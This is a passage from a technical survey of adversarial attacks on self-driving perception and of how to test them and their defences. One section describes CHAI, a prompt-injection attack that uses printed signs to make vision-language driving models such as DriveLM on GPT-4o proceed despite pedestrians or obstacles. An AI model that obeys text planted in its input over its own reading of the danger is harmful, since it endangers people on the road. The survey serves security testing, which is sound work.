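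The 60 km/h result does not show how a self-driving car would respond at that speed, because Sato and colleagues tested the effect on a complete driving system separately, at 5 km/h. They ran this removal test on a private road at night with a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, and kept the speed low to avoid damage.

*PhantomLiDAR* (2025) manipulates a lidar's output with electromagnetic interference instead of light. The interference couples into the receiving circuit, the internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam. Pulse fingerprinting checks incoming light, so there is little reason to expect it to stop interference that does not enter through the optics.

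*ECCV 2026 Paper Acceptance* (2026), a notice from IZMD, a research centre at the University of Wuppertal, describes a robustness comparison of four lidar detectors. It reports the conclusion that a better benchmark score does not mean a safer car.

### Losing the map

Lidar also helps a car work out where it is. In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), the software shifts and turns each new scan until it fits the map built from earlier scans, then estimates the car's movement from that adjustment. False points can cause a wrong fit, and the estimated position may then drift towards the next lane even if the object detector still works perfectly.

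*SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduced a score for how easily spoofing disturbs this fit, used it to guide the attack, and misled the positioning of a lidar-equipped robot over a long route. Such attacks often failed in city streets and inside buildings, where many distinct features constrain the fit. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) raised the success rate there by injecting shapes that change over time to suit the matching procedure. It also found that inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own motion, can reveal the attack. Hiding a few distinctive parts of the surroundings from the lidar can also cause drift, so an attacker may not need a laser.

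### Does a second kind of sensor remove the problem?

The case for combining sensors is that they fail for different reasons. A laser aimed at the lidar can leave the camera unaffected, and ink on a sign barely changes the distances the lidar measures. If a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle once in 100 encounters, and their misses are independent, both will miss it once in 10,000 encounters.

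That multiplication holds for chance failures, but if an attacker finds one object that defeats both sensors, the misses are no longer independent. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, did this by altering an object's shape, which affects both where laser pulses land and how the surface looks in an image. They optimised the surfaces of everyday objects, such as a traffic cone, against the camera and lidar networks together. The attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time across several objects and fusion methods, and it also worked on 3D-printed objects. In simulation, a car running an industry-grade driving system hit the object in every run.

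This result disproves the claim that sensor fusion removes the problem, but doesn't show how much fusion helps. The attackers knew the networks' parameters and had to manufacture an object, which is more work than printing a sticker. A fair comparison would give the same attacker the same budget against each sensor alone and against both together.

An attack's success also depends on the rule for combining the sensors. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an appearing attack on one sensor can stop it. A hiding attack on one sensor can make the car drive on if both must agree before it brakes. A fusion network learns some mixture of these rules from its training data, and the tester can't tell directly which one it will apply to a given object.

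Many newer systems merge their inputs earlier. A network combines the views from several cameras, sometimes with lidar points, into a single grid of the surroundings seen from above, called a bird's-eye view, and detects objects on that grid. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared camera detectors with and without such a grid. Detectors with the grid were more stable under natural changes and common image corruptions but more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, so testing only natural disturbances would favor the detectors that are weaker against an attacker. Adding lidar improved the results, but a fused network was still vulnerable to perturbations of both the images and the lidar points.

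### Distance from two images

A car can also estimate distance with two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the left and right images, while a distant one hardly shifts. Stereo software looks for the same small region in both images and records its sideways shift, called the disparity. As *An Image-Based Path Planning Algorithm Using a UAV Equipped with Stereo Vision* (2025) explains for a drone, the software can then calculate depth from the disparity, the focal length and the distance between the cameras, called the baseline:

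depth = focal length × baseline / disparity

With an illustrative focal length of 1,000 pixels and baseline of 0.3 m, an object 10 m away has a disparity of 30 pixels. If the object has vertical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a region of the left image also matches the right image at disparities of 20 and 40 pixels, which put the object at 15 m and 7.5 m. As the car approaches, the disparity and the stripe spacing grow in the same proportion, so a match that is off by one stripe gives the same relative error at every distance. The A4 prints described earlier lost their effect when the camera moved back by a metre, but this ambiguity does not depend on fine detail at one scale.

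The University of Florida's September announcement, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), describes new work on this weakness. A team led by Sara Rampazzi, with two universities in Japan, tested several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and neural networks, and found it in all of them. In a driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small, well-placed pattern can be enough. The announcement gives no success rates or error sizes. The team will present the study in November at ACM CCS, a computer security conference.

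Rampazzi stresses that repeated patterns also occur naturally, for example on fences, so fences belong in the operating distribution. Stripes chosen by an attacker need a separate test because random sampling of streets will seldom produce the worst spacing.

Stripes that work in an image file may fail on the road. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that patches made by repeating an optimised texture performed poorly once printed. Regular gaps between the repeats made the patches much more effective, and the optimised versions misled two stereo networks, RAFT-Stereo and STTR, as well as a commercial Intel RealSense depth camera.

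Patterns also seem to transfer better than patches optimised pixel by pixel, which often exploit details of a single network. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searches over visual patterns instead of individual pixels. In its road test, a ground robot approached one patch of each kind, placed side by side, from a distance of 10 m to 2 m. The robot carried no lidar, so the evaluation used estimated disparities as the ground truth. These are adequate for comparing two patches, but less so for measuring an error in metres.

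*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole vehicle with a texture that makes its estimated depth blend into the background. In a full driving system, the textures led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning. *DoubleStar* (2021) creates false matches with light. It shines two light sources at a stereo camera, and the software pairs the glare from one source in the left image with the glare from the other in the right. Depending on the pairing, the software reports an object that is too near or too far.

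### Damage to the camera itself

An attacker with physical access to a car can mislead its cameras without altering the scene. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attack called SLASH, in which scratches on a lens or its protective cover turn incoming light into streaks. The attack mainly targets single-camera depth estimation, where a network infers distance from visual cues in one image. In tests with both real cameras and digitally rendered images, the streaks clearly shifted the distances estimated by a depth network and a 3D object detector.

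In a separate physical experiment, a scratched cover on one camera of a stereo pair corrupted the depth estimate, even though the other camera was clean. A second camera helps only if the software can work out which of the two to trust, and even then stereo matching needs both images. Scratches are fixed to the camera, but the streaks they cause depend on the light, so a perturbation budget based on changed pixels would vary from scene to scene. The tester can limit the scratched area of the cover instead.

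### Signs that a driving model obeys

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text. One of them, DriveLM, sends the model six camera images and a series of questions, such as which objects are important and which actions would be safe. It then asks for an action such as braking or turning left. The images and questions enter the same language model, and the design does not firmly separate the engineers' instructions from words in the scene. When someone plants instructions in such input, security researchers call it prompt injection.

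*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used printed signs to attack driving models that read text. The team, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University, presented the work in 2026. With pedestrians on the crossing, DriveLM ignored one sign that read "Proceed" but obeyed another with the same word in different colours.

CHAI therefore searches for the wording first, then the appearance. A separate language model generates short commands, the attacker pastes each one into several images as a plain sign, and the results guide the next command. This yields about ten promising phrases. The second stage samples combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, keeps those that succeed on the most images, and draws the next samples closer to them. The attacker needs only the questions that the driving system sends to the model and the model's answers,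 not gradients. One sign has to work on many images for the same reason that printed patches have to work at many distances.

The signs made DriveLM, running on GPT-4o, give the attacker's chosen action 81.8 per cent of the time on the photographs used in the search. The rate was about 54.7 per cent with InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model whose parameters are public. The table gives the results on photographs not used in the search and on a small robotic car.

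| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

On the new photographs, InternVL chose the attacker's action a third of the time even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates to its better reading of text. If they are right, a model that reads better may be easier to hijack, and accuracy on ordinary roads would again be a poor guide to security.

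They also tested the two stages separately, using signs meant to make DriveLM proceed. With GPT-4o, the success rate was 66 per cent when they tested the listed phrases in plain colours, 58 per cent when they used a random phrase from the list in optimised colours, and 84 per cent when they optimised both. The random phrase came from a list the first stage had already selected, so this comparison understates how much the wording matters.

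In the robotic car test, a second vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. In one case GPT-4o described the obstacle, noted that moving forward could cause a collision, and still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. The percentages count the commands the model returned, not collisions, and come from photographs taken by the car's camera in different positions and lighting. The runs without an attack had no sign. A comparison with a blank sign, or one with irrelevant text, would have shown how much of the effect came from the instruction itself.

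UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports the DriveLM figure as "81.8% success on driverless cars". The experiments used no full-size car. The photographs came from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and both models were general-purpose products not trained for driving. The DriveLM test scored the model's chosen action, with no independent emergency brake to overrule it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and the results can't be applied to its successors or to a manufacturer's own network without new tests.

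Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, writes that the attack is not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet. He also says that it can push a system through its redundant safety measures, but the driving tests don't support this claim because they included no such measures. They do show that the tested models can follow a stranger's sign even when the models themselves describe the danger. Any manufacturer that lets such a model choose actions has to show what prevents this in its own car.

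### What a budget means for a readable sign

For a faint overlay, a small perturbation budget also supports the assumption that the right answer has not changed, since a person would see the same scene. It does not support that assumption for a readable sign, because everyone can see the sign and the car sometimes ought to obey it. Burbano and colleagues point to flaggers, the workers who direct traffic around roadworks, whose signs already confuse some autonomous vehicles. Two signs of the same size and colour may differ only in who is holding them, and counting changed pixels does not capture that difference.

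The tester can still limit the attacker by specifying the sign's maximum size, permitted positions and permitted wording. These limits leave a finite but large set of possible signs. Ten phrases, with any 8-bit RGB colour for the letters and any for the background, give about 2.8 quadrillion signs, before counting differences in position and typeface. CHAI samples only a tiny fraction of them.

Burbano and colleagues suggest adapting certificates against patches, which prove that a model's decision stays the same whatever appears in a region up to a given size. Such a certificate would cover every misleading sign that fits in the region, but it would also guarantee that a genuine sign of that size, such as a flagger's stop sign, could not change the car's decision. The tester therefore has to specify which written instructions the car should follow, from whom and in what circumstances, before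 counting a changed decision as a failure.

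## Measuring whether a perception error changes how the car drives

A wrong output from a perception network is dangerous only if it changes the car's speed or path enough, and for long enough, to break a safety condition. Suppose a steering error turns the road wheels by 1 degree at 30 mph, in a car with 2.7 m between its axles. If the wheels respond at once, the car accelerates sideways at about 1.2 m/s². At 20 frames a second, an error that lasts one frame moves the car about 6 cm off course over the next second, while one that lasts the whole second moves it about 58 cm.

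Feedback can shrink or enlarge that drift. After a single bad frame, the next clean frame shows the car slightly off centre, and a sound controller steers back. If the perturbation is still in view, or if the training data included no such off-centre views, the next command may increase the drift.

### Where errors stop and where they grow

Wang and colleagues filmed attacked stop signs with a phone to measure how often each detector found them. They then randomly deleted a simulated car's stop-sign detections to match the measured rates. The car never crossed the stop line in tests of five pairings of attack and detector, each at three speeds. The car's tracker helps explain this result, because it removes short errors before they reach the planner.

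Random deletion makes each miss independent of the previous one, whereas glare or an awkward angle can cause many misses in a row. At a miss rate of 9.6 per cent, the estimated probability of six misses in a row is less than one in a million, but this estimate assumes independence. If each miss instead makes the next one 90 per cent likely, the probability that six given consecutive frames are all misses is 5.7 per cent. Replaying the recorded sequence of hits and misses would have avoided the assumption.

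Wang and colleagues' redesigned attack, SysAdv, accounted for the car's braking distance. It also corrected the range of sign sizes used in the optimisation, which had not matched the sizes a camera sees from an approaching car. Together, these changes raised the violation rate from zero to around 70%.

Later stages can also carry an error forward. OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, keeps the car centred in its lane using a network that outputs the two lane lines, a confidence score for each, and a predicted path for the car. The planner aims for the middle of the lane when confidence is high and relies more on the predicted path when confidence is low, which is a reasonable fallback on a road with worn markings.

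In *WIP: End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering Systems*, Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021) placed a patch resembling dirt on a simulated road and followed its effect through OpenPilot. Confidence in both lane lines fell sharply before the car reached the patch. The planner therefore fell back on the predicted path, but the patch had bent that to the left as well. The fallback gave no protection because the same network produced both the lane lines and the predicted path. The car strayed more than 1 m, into the opposite lane, and returned to its own lane after the patch.

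They also varied how much of the patch the attacker could alter. The car left its lane when 50 or 30 per cent of the patch's pixels could differ from the road colour. At 10 per cent it stayed in the lane but drove less steadily. These results are preliminary, with one plotted trajectory per setting, so they explain the mechanism but don't give a failure rate.

The patch comes from *Dirty Road Can Attack*, published by Sato, Shen and colleagues in 2021. According to Liang and colleagues, the attacker records camera images on a chosen road and combines them with a model of the car's motion to find the patch that pushes the car furthest off course. In the original experiments, the attack made the car leave its lane within a second with a high success rate. On a highway, this meant moving sideways by more than 0.735 m.

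### Chains of failure in published attacks

The road patch is what Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues call a targeted attack. The attacker chooses a perception error that should cause a particular failure, such as a steering command with the opposite sign that sends the car out of its lane. In an untargeted attack, the attacker causes any error and observes what the car does. Targeted attacks are more effective but require more knowledge of the system.

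In the 21 papers they classified, different perception errors tended to end in different failures:

| Error in the network | Usual result on the road |
|---|---|
| Wrong steering angle | The car leaves its path and sometimes hits a roadside object |
| Missed or invented object | Sudden braking, unwanted acceleration or a crash |
| Wrong class or wrong decision | The car ignores a sign or light, or hits another vehicle |

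Some attacks work by slowing perception down. SlowTrack, one of the 21, adds so many fake boxes that detection and tracking take longer, and it caused crashes with a 95 per cent success rate. At 30 mph, a car travels another 1.3 m for every tenth of a second of delay. A tester who scores only the accuracy of the boxes would not measure the delay.

The reviewed papers can't show how often perception errors lead to crashes, because Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues excluded papers that reported no system-level failure. Most of the experiments took place in simulators, and most gave the attacker full knowledge of the network but little knowledge of the rest of the car. The review found a lack of research into why some attacks on a network never make the vehicle fail. Recording only the final outcome of a test will not fill that gap, because a run without a crash doesn't show whether the tracker,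 the planner or the brakes prevented one.

### Early tests on production cars

Researchers began testing attacks on production cars before most of this simulation work. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) attacked a production car's speed-sign reader without access to its network. They computed about 1,500 altered signs on their own classifier, showed them on a television screen, and photographed the screen from several angles and distances. They then used a separate classifier as a stand-in for the car. About 100 signs fooled this classifier in more than 90 per cent of the usable views, and from these they chose a smaller set by hand to print.

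The researchers drove past the printed signs on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h and read the results from the car's internal data network. Around 40 per cent of the signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. All the signs had already passed two rounds of selection, so an attacker who printed signs at random should expect a lower success rate.

The 40 per cent figure also depends on how Morgulis and colleagues scored the attacks. They counted an attack as a success if the car read the attacker's chosen speed or if the sign reader froze, which it sometimes did for about a minute, and as a failure if the car ignored the sign. A test of hiding attacks would count an ignored sign as a success, so the 40 per cent can't be compared directly with a hiding rate.

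Morgulis and colleagues also summarise a 2019 security study of a Tesla by Tencent Keen Security Lab. The lab set off the automatic wipers by showing noise on an electronic display in front of the car. It found that heavily blurring a lane marking could stop the car from detecting it, and that stickers on the road could create a false lane. They report that the lab had not yet demonstrated the false lane in real driving conditions.

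### Thirty combinations on four production cars

These early tests each used one car, so they could not show whether an attack works on production cars in general. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which a team from the University of California, Irvine, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models. Each came from a different brand among Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but the team did not disclose which car was which.

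The team reproduced three hiding attacks that had already transferred between networks in physical tests: Robust Physical Perturbations, SIB and FTE. FTE is a 2022 method whose designers had reported success on an unnamed production car. The team computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. The four cars gave five pairings of a car with a sign type it could read, so there were 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations of pairing, attack and surrogate.

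They drove towards each sign three times at 5 mph from about 50 m away, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to react to it. For a speed limit sign, this was when the car passed it.

| Car | Signs it reads | Remembers a sign after it disappears | Combinations tested | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
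| C1 | Stop | No | 6 | 0 |
| C2 | Stop, 25 mph | Yes | 12 | 2 |
| C3 | 25 mph | Yes | 6 | 0 |
| C4 | 25 mph | Yes | 6 | 0 |

Twenty-eight combinations never worked. Two worked in all three runs, both hiding the stop sign from C2. These were Robust Physical Perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5. FTE, which had the highest transfer rate in its original paper, failed on every car.

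The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Poor reproduction probably does not explain the gap, because the reproduced attacks performed about as well as the originals, or better, on the networks they were designed for. However, the two percentages are not directly comparable, because the original papers mostly scored individual frames from research networks, while the Irvine team scored whole approaches in production cars.

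Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any one combination precisely. If none of the three succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, by the zero-failure formula with successes in place of failures. If all three succeed, the true rate could be as low as 37 per cent.

Significance can be calculated for a single combination even if its results did not vary. The Irvine team argues that it can't, and that a few more runs would be unlikely to change the results. Their practical objection is stronger, because three runs with each sign already took more than two hours per car, and 30 would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change. Even if none of the 30 runs succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would be 9.5 per cent.

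The 18 speed-limit combinations had no successes in 54 runs in total. If the runs were independent, pooling them gives a tighter upper bound of about 5 per cent on the average success rate across the combinations. One combination could still have a much higher rate, and the bound applies only to these prints, cars and conditions.

The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes every sale by all five possible brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four. A brand's other models may use different cameras or software, so the estimate is closer to an optimistic guess than a minimum.

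All of these tests measured what the car displayed while a person drove. The team did not test whether a car would have braked for the sign, so these are system-level results for the sign reader but only intermediate results for the vehicle.

### What a car's memory does to an attack

To find out why so many attacks failed, the team showed a genuine sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there in every run, even after 60 seconds, but C1 never did. Ordinary trackers keep a lost object for three seconds at most.

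Because of this memory, a hiding attack must work throughout the approach, while an appearing attack has to work only once. The team used this difference to define two measures that a tester can calculate from frame-by-frame results.

Suppose the car needs to see a sign for time t before storing it. At speed v, the car travels vt in that time, so an approach of length d contains m = d/(vt) windows in which the car could store the sign. If the attack succeeds in each window independently with probability f, it hides the sign throughout the approach with probability f^m.

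In practice f changes with distance. Testers usually divide the approach into n equal segments and measure a success rate fᵢ in each. Every segment contains m/n windows, so each fᵢ enters the product m/n times:

SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

For an appearing attack, 1 − fᵢ is the chance that a window in segment i passes without a false detection. The attack fails only if this happens in every window, so

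SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

The Irvine team tested the Robust Physical Perturbations attack on the network it was computed for, over the last 30 m before a stop sign. The attack hid the sign in 41.8, 10.0, 23.8, 65.4, 99.9 and 100 per cent of frames in the six 5 m segments, ordered from nearest to farthest. The average is 56.8 per cent, which makes the attack seem fairly effective.

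At 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and with a memory time of 0.5 s, each window is 6.7 m long. The approach contains 4.47 windows, or 0.746 per segment. Multiplying the six rates gives 0.0065, and raising this to the power 0.746 gives 0.023, so the attack would hide the sign for the whole approach about 2 per cent of the time. The segment from 5 to 10 m lowers this figure the most, because the detector found the sign in 90 per cent of frames there.

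| Attack | Average success per frame | SysHA at 30 mph, 0.5 s | The team's average SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Physical Perturbations | 56.8% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 0.5% | 5.2% |

The last column averages over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and memory times from 0.05 to 1 second. The team averaged over memory times because it knew only that one second was long enough to store a sign. For Robust Physical Perturbations at 30 mph, the figure falls from 15 per cent with a memory time of one second to less than one in a hundred million with a tenth of a second.

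Speed matters in the same way. For SIB with a memory time of 0.5 s, the formula gives an attack success rate of 49.5 per cent at 30 mph but only 1.5 per cent at 5 mph, because a slow car has six times as many chances to store the sign. The rooftop tests therefore favoured the three cars with memory, and the low attack success rate in those tests is weak evidence that the same signs would fail at normal road speed.

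Memory can't explain the whole result either, because C1 has no such memory but resisted all six attacks, and C2 has it but was the only car that any attack defeated. Differences between the cars' detectors and the surrogates probably account for much of the pattern, but the team could not inspect the cars' software to confirm this.

The same memory helps appearing attacks. With five windows and a 50 per cent chance of success in each, a hiding attack, which must succeed in all five, works 3.1 per cent of the time, while an appearing attack, which needs only one, works 96.9 per cent of the time. The team found that SIB's hiding attack succeeded about three times as often per frame as its appearing attack. Under the new measures, the appearing attack succeeded more often, at 87.6 per cent compared with 45.1 per cent for hiding. When the team tested the attacks on six other networks, the figures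 were 64.2 per cent for appearing and 12.4 per cent for hiding.

These gaps depend on the assumption that windows are independent. The same print, sunlight and camera persist throughout an approach, so an attack that works in one window is probably more likely to work in the next. In the extreme case, a single factor such as glare determines the outcome in every window. A hiding attack then succeeds as often as it does in its worst window, which is 10 per cent for Robust Physical Perturbations rather than 2.3 per cent. In the example with five equal windows, hiding and appearing attacks would both succeed 50 per cent of the time, and memory would give neither attack an advantage.

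If the success rates per window are equal, hiding a sign in every window cannot be more likely than making one appear in at least one window. This holds even if the windows are not independent, but the difference between the two probabilities depends on how outcomes in different windows are related. A tester can measure that dependence directly by recording repeated full approaches, scoring each as a whole, and comparing the result with the product of the rates per window.

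The measures also treat the share of frames in which an attack succeeds as its chance of succeeding over a whole window. At 20 frames a second, a half-second window contains ten frames. If one detection were enough for the car to store the sign, the attack would have to succeed in all ten. If the car needed several detections, the attack could fail in a few frames and still succeed over the window. SysHA is therefore useful for showing that an average can mislead, but less useful for predicting how an attack would affect a particular car.

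### End-to-end networks in closed loop

An end-to-end network has no separate sign memory to inspect, so a tester has to let it drive. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) did this in *AD²* with Transfuser and Interfuser, two networks that combine cameras with lidar. The networks drove a 1,130 m route with dense traffic in the driving simulator CARLA. The attacks changed only the camera images.

One attack blurred the images to imitate what sound waves do to a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured strips like those electromagnetic interference can cause, and a third added faint patterns that object detectors mistake for objects. The attacker could not query the driving network. In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99 per cent. The researchers also applied the blur to every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame. They report that intermittent perturbations were enough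 to cause catastrophic failures, which means that clean frames in between do not guarantee recovery.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

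Very different failures can produce similar combined scores. A car that stops permanently after 40 per cent of the route without hitting anything scores 40, while a car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes scores 50. A fall from 100 to 1 could mean that the car stopped after 11 m, or that it drove the whole route and hit seven pedestrians. Safety tests therefore need to report route completion and each type of collision separately. The study used only one route, so its 99 per cent drop shows how severe the effect can be but does not measure how common it is.

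Newer evaluations often use Bench2Drive, a benchmark with 220 short CARLA routes and 44 kinds of interactive situation. Its success rate, the share of routes a network completes without an infraction, is easier to interpret than its driving score, which is calculated in two ways. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that one version multiplies the score by 0.7 for each slow-driving infraction, while the other reports speed separately and allows more time. The driving network Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the stricter version and 73.86 under the other. If a tester scored clean runs with one version and attacked runs with the other, a difference of about eight points could appear even if the attack had no effect.

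Slow or stationary driving also distorts the benchmark's comfort measure. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that the measure correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still across eight driving models. Their corrected measure, based on distance, reduced the correlation to 0.06. With the original measure, a perturbation that makes a car freeze could appear to improve its driving.

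Other closed-loop tests change the traffic instead of the sensor data. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, among simulated vehicles that behaved adversarially, and both models performed notably worse. In one case, UniAD planned an evasive path but still collided. The cameras showed the other vehicles accurately, so these models can crash without a perception attack. A crash during a perturbed run is therefore not enough to show that the perturbation caused it.

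### Running the comparison

The tester first defines failure by what the vehicle does. For a hidden stop sign, failure could mean that any part of the car crosses the stop line before the car has stopped. For a false sign, it could mean braking harder than a stated limit with nothing in the way. The tester should also specify how to count runs in which the car freezes, leaves the route or needs a safety driver, since leaving these out can make either the car or the attack look better.

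Every run with the perturbation needs a matching run without it. In a simulator, both can use the same starting position, traffic and random seed. On a track, the tester can alternate clean and altered signs so that changes in the light affect both. A third set of runs, using an ordinary pattern of the same size, shows how much of the effect comes from covering part of the sign and how much from the optimised pattern.

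Only pairs of runs with different outcomes are evidence of an effect. Suppose the outcomes differ in five pairs, and in all five the car fails only when the perturbation is present. If the perturbation made no difference, the failure in each pair would be equally likely to occur with or without it, and the probability that all five occurred with it would be 1 in 32. Pairs in which the car fails both times reveal a problem with the car but are not evidence that the perturbation has an effect.

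Tests should vary speed because it has opposing effects on an attack. A faster car captures fewer frames, which helps a hiding attack, but it also needs to brake earlier, so the attack has to work from farther away. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 15 m to stop from 30 mph needs about 20 m from 35 mph. Tests should also vary other parts of the approach, including the car's position in its lane, the angle of the sign and the direction of the sun. If the claim covers a distribution of approaches, the tester should draw them from that distribution. Runs at hand-picked difficult speeds help find failures, but they can't be used to estimate how often failures occur.

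At the model level, the tester should report the success rate in each distance band and how many consecutive misses occur, streak by streak, because an average hides both. At the system level, the tester should report the number of failures and test runs for each condition, with a confidence bound. To show where each error stopped propagating, the tester should also record when the tracker started or stopped tracking an object, what speed the planner requested and when the brakes engaged.

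If the attack often fools the network but never causes the failure event, the tester should redesign the attack, as Wang and colleagues did with SysAdv, before concluding that the car is robust. The tester can use the recorded runs to find which stage stopped the error, then optimise the next perturbation against that stage.

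## Testing a system that has defences

A defence is a component or training method that engineers add to stop perception errors. A tracker sometimes stops them too, though nobody designed it to. A tester has to find out whether a defence stops attacks designed to get past it, and how it affects the car's driving when nobody is attacking.

### How the defences work

Adversarial training uses attacked images as training examples. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training makes the average of the worst losses within the budget small:

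min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and L the loss. Engineers can't compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so at each training step they run an iterated gradient attack against the current parameters, then adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the resulting images. With ten attack steps, an update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one. The protection also depends on the perturbation budget used in training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that training on per-pixel perturbations gives only limited robustness to perturbations measured in other ways. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) adapts the method to networks that output driving commands.

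Input cleaning alters each frame before it reaches the network, to remove the perturbation while keeping the scene. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. Bit-depth reduction rounds colours to fewer levels, which erases many small changes. Randomisation resizes or pads the frame by a random amount, or adds noise, which disrupts a finely tuned pattern. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images, can also repair a frame. One such method, DiffPIR, alternates between removing noise and moving the result back towards the camera frame.

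Detection raises an alarm if something about the frame is inconsistent, but does not alter the frame. Feature squeezing runs the network on the frame and on a simplified copy, and raises an alarm if the two outputs differ by more than a threshold. In *AD²*, Sahu and colleagues train a classifier to check whether cameras with overlapping views agree and whether successive frames follow from one another. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) applies the check on successive frames to vehicles that share lidar perception. The similarity between successive outputs stayed high in normal driving but often fell below 0.3 under three standard attacks, none of which was designed to keep it high. Other monitors use a Bayesian estimate of the network's confidence.

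Cross-checks compare the network's output with another sensor or with what is physically possible. If the estimated distance to the car ahead jumps from 20 m to 55 m between frames 50 milliseconds apart, that car would have to be pulling away at 700 m/s, which is impossible. The check is less useful against a gradual error, because an attacker who adds 5 m/s of false motion reaches the same 35 m error in seven seconds without an impossible jump. Comparing two cameras is also less useful against a printed patch, because the patch is a real object that both cameras see.

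### Attacks and defences on OpenPilot and YOLO

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared several of these defences on Supercombo, the OpenPilot network that estimates the distance to the car ahead, and on YOLOv8, set up to detect only stop signs. To test Supercombo, they placed perturbations on the car ahead in recorded driving videos and measured how much the distance estimate differed from the estimate for the clean frame.

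The table gives the average error in estimated distance, in metres. A positive error means the car ahead was estimated to be farther away than it is. Auto-PGD is an iterated gradient attack that adjusts its own step size, and CAP-Attack updates a patch on the car ahead from frame to frame. The study does not report distance errors for defended networks on clean frames. The nearest substitute is their error under weak random noise, which barely affected the undefended network.

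| Defence | Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | CAP-Attack, 0–20 m | Weak noise, 0–20 m | Weak noise, 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 29.62 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Median blurring | 25.57 | 25.55 | −0.02 | −1.89 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.87 | 28.17 | 1.66 | −2.57 |
| Randomisation | 5.04 | 4.73 | 4.51 | −24.18 |
| Adversarial training, mixed attacks | 5.84 | 4.89 | 0.25 | −43.04 |
| Diffusion model | 4.98 | 8.42 | −1.06 | −5.27 |

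Randomisation seems to remove most of the attack's effect at close range. The remaining error is nearly as large under weak noise, so most of it probably comes from the defence itself. At long range, the defence makes a car 70 m away seem about 46 m away, which could cause needless braking.

The error of −43.04 m for adversarial training is harder to interpret, because the same network erred by less than 1.5 m at the same distance under each of the three stronger attacks. Chen, Wang and colleagues treat the large error as a real drawback of the training, but it is so much larger than the others that somebody should repeat the measurement. The averages also use signed errors, so errors of +10 m and −10 m cancel out. Average absolute errors would have been more informative.

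For stop signs, the next table shows recall, the percentage of signs that the detector found.

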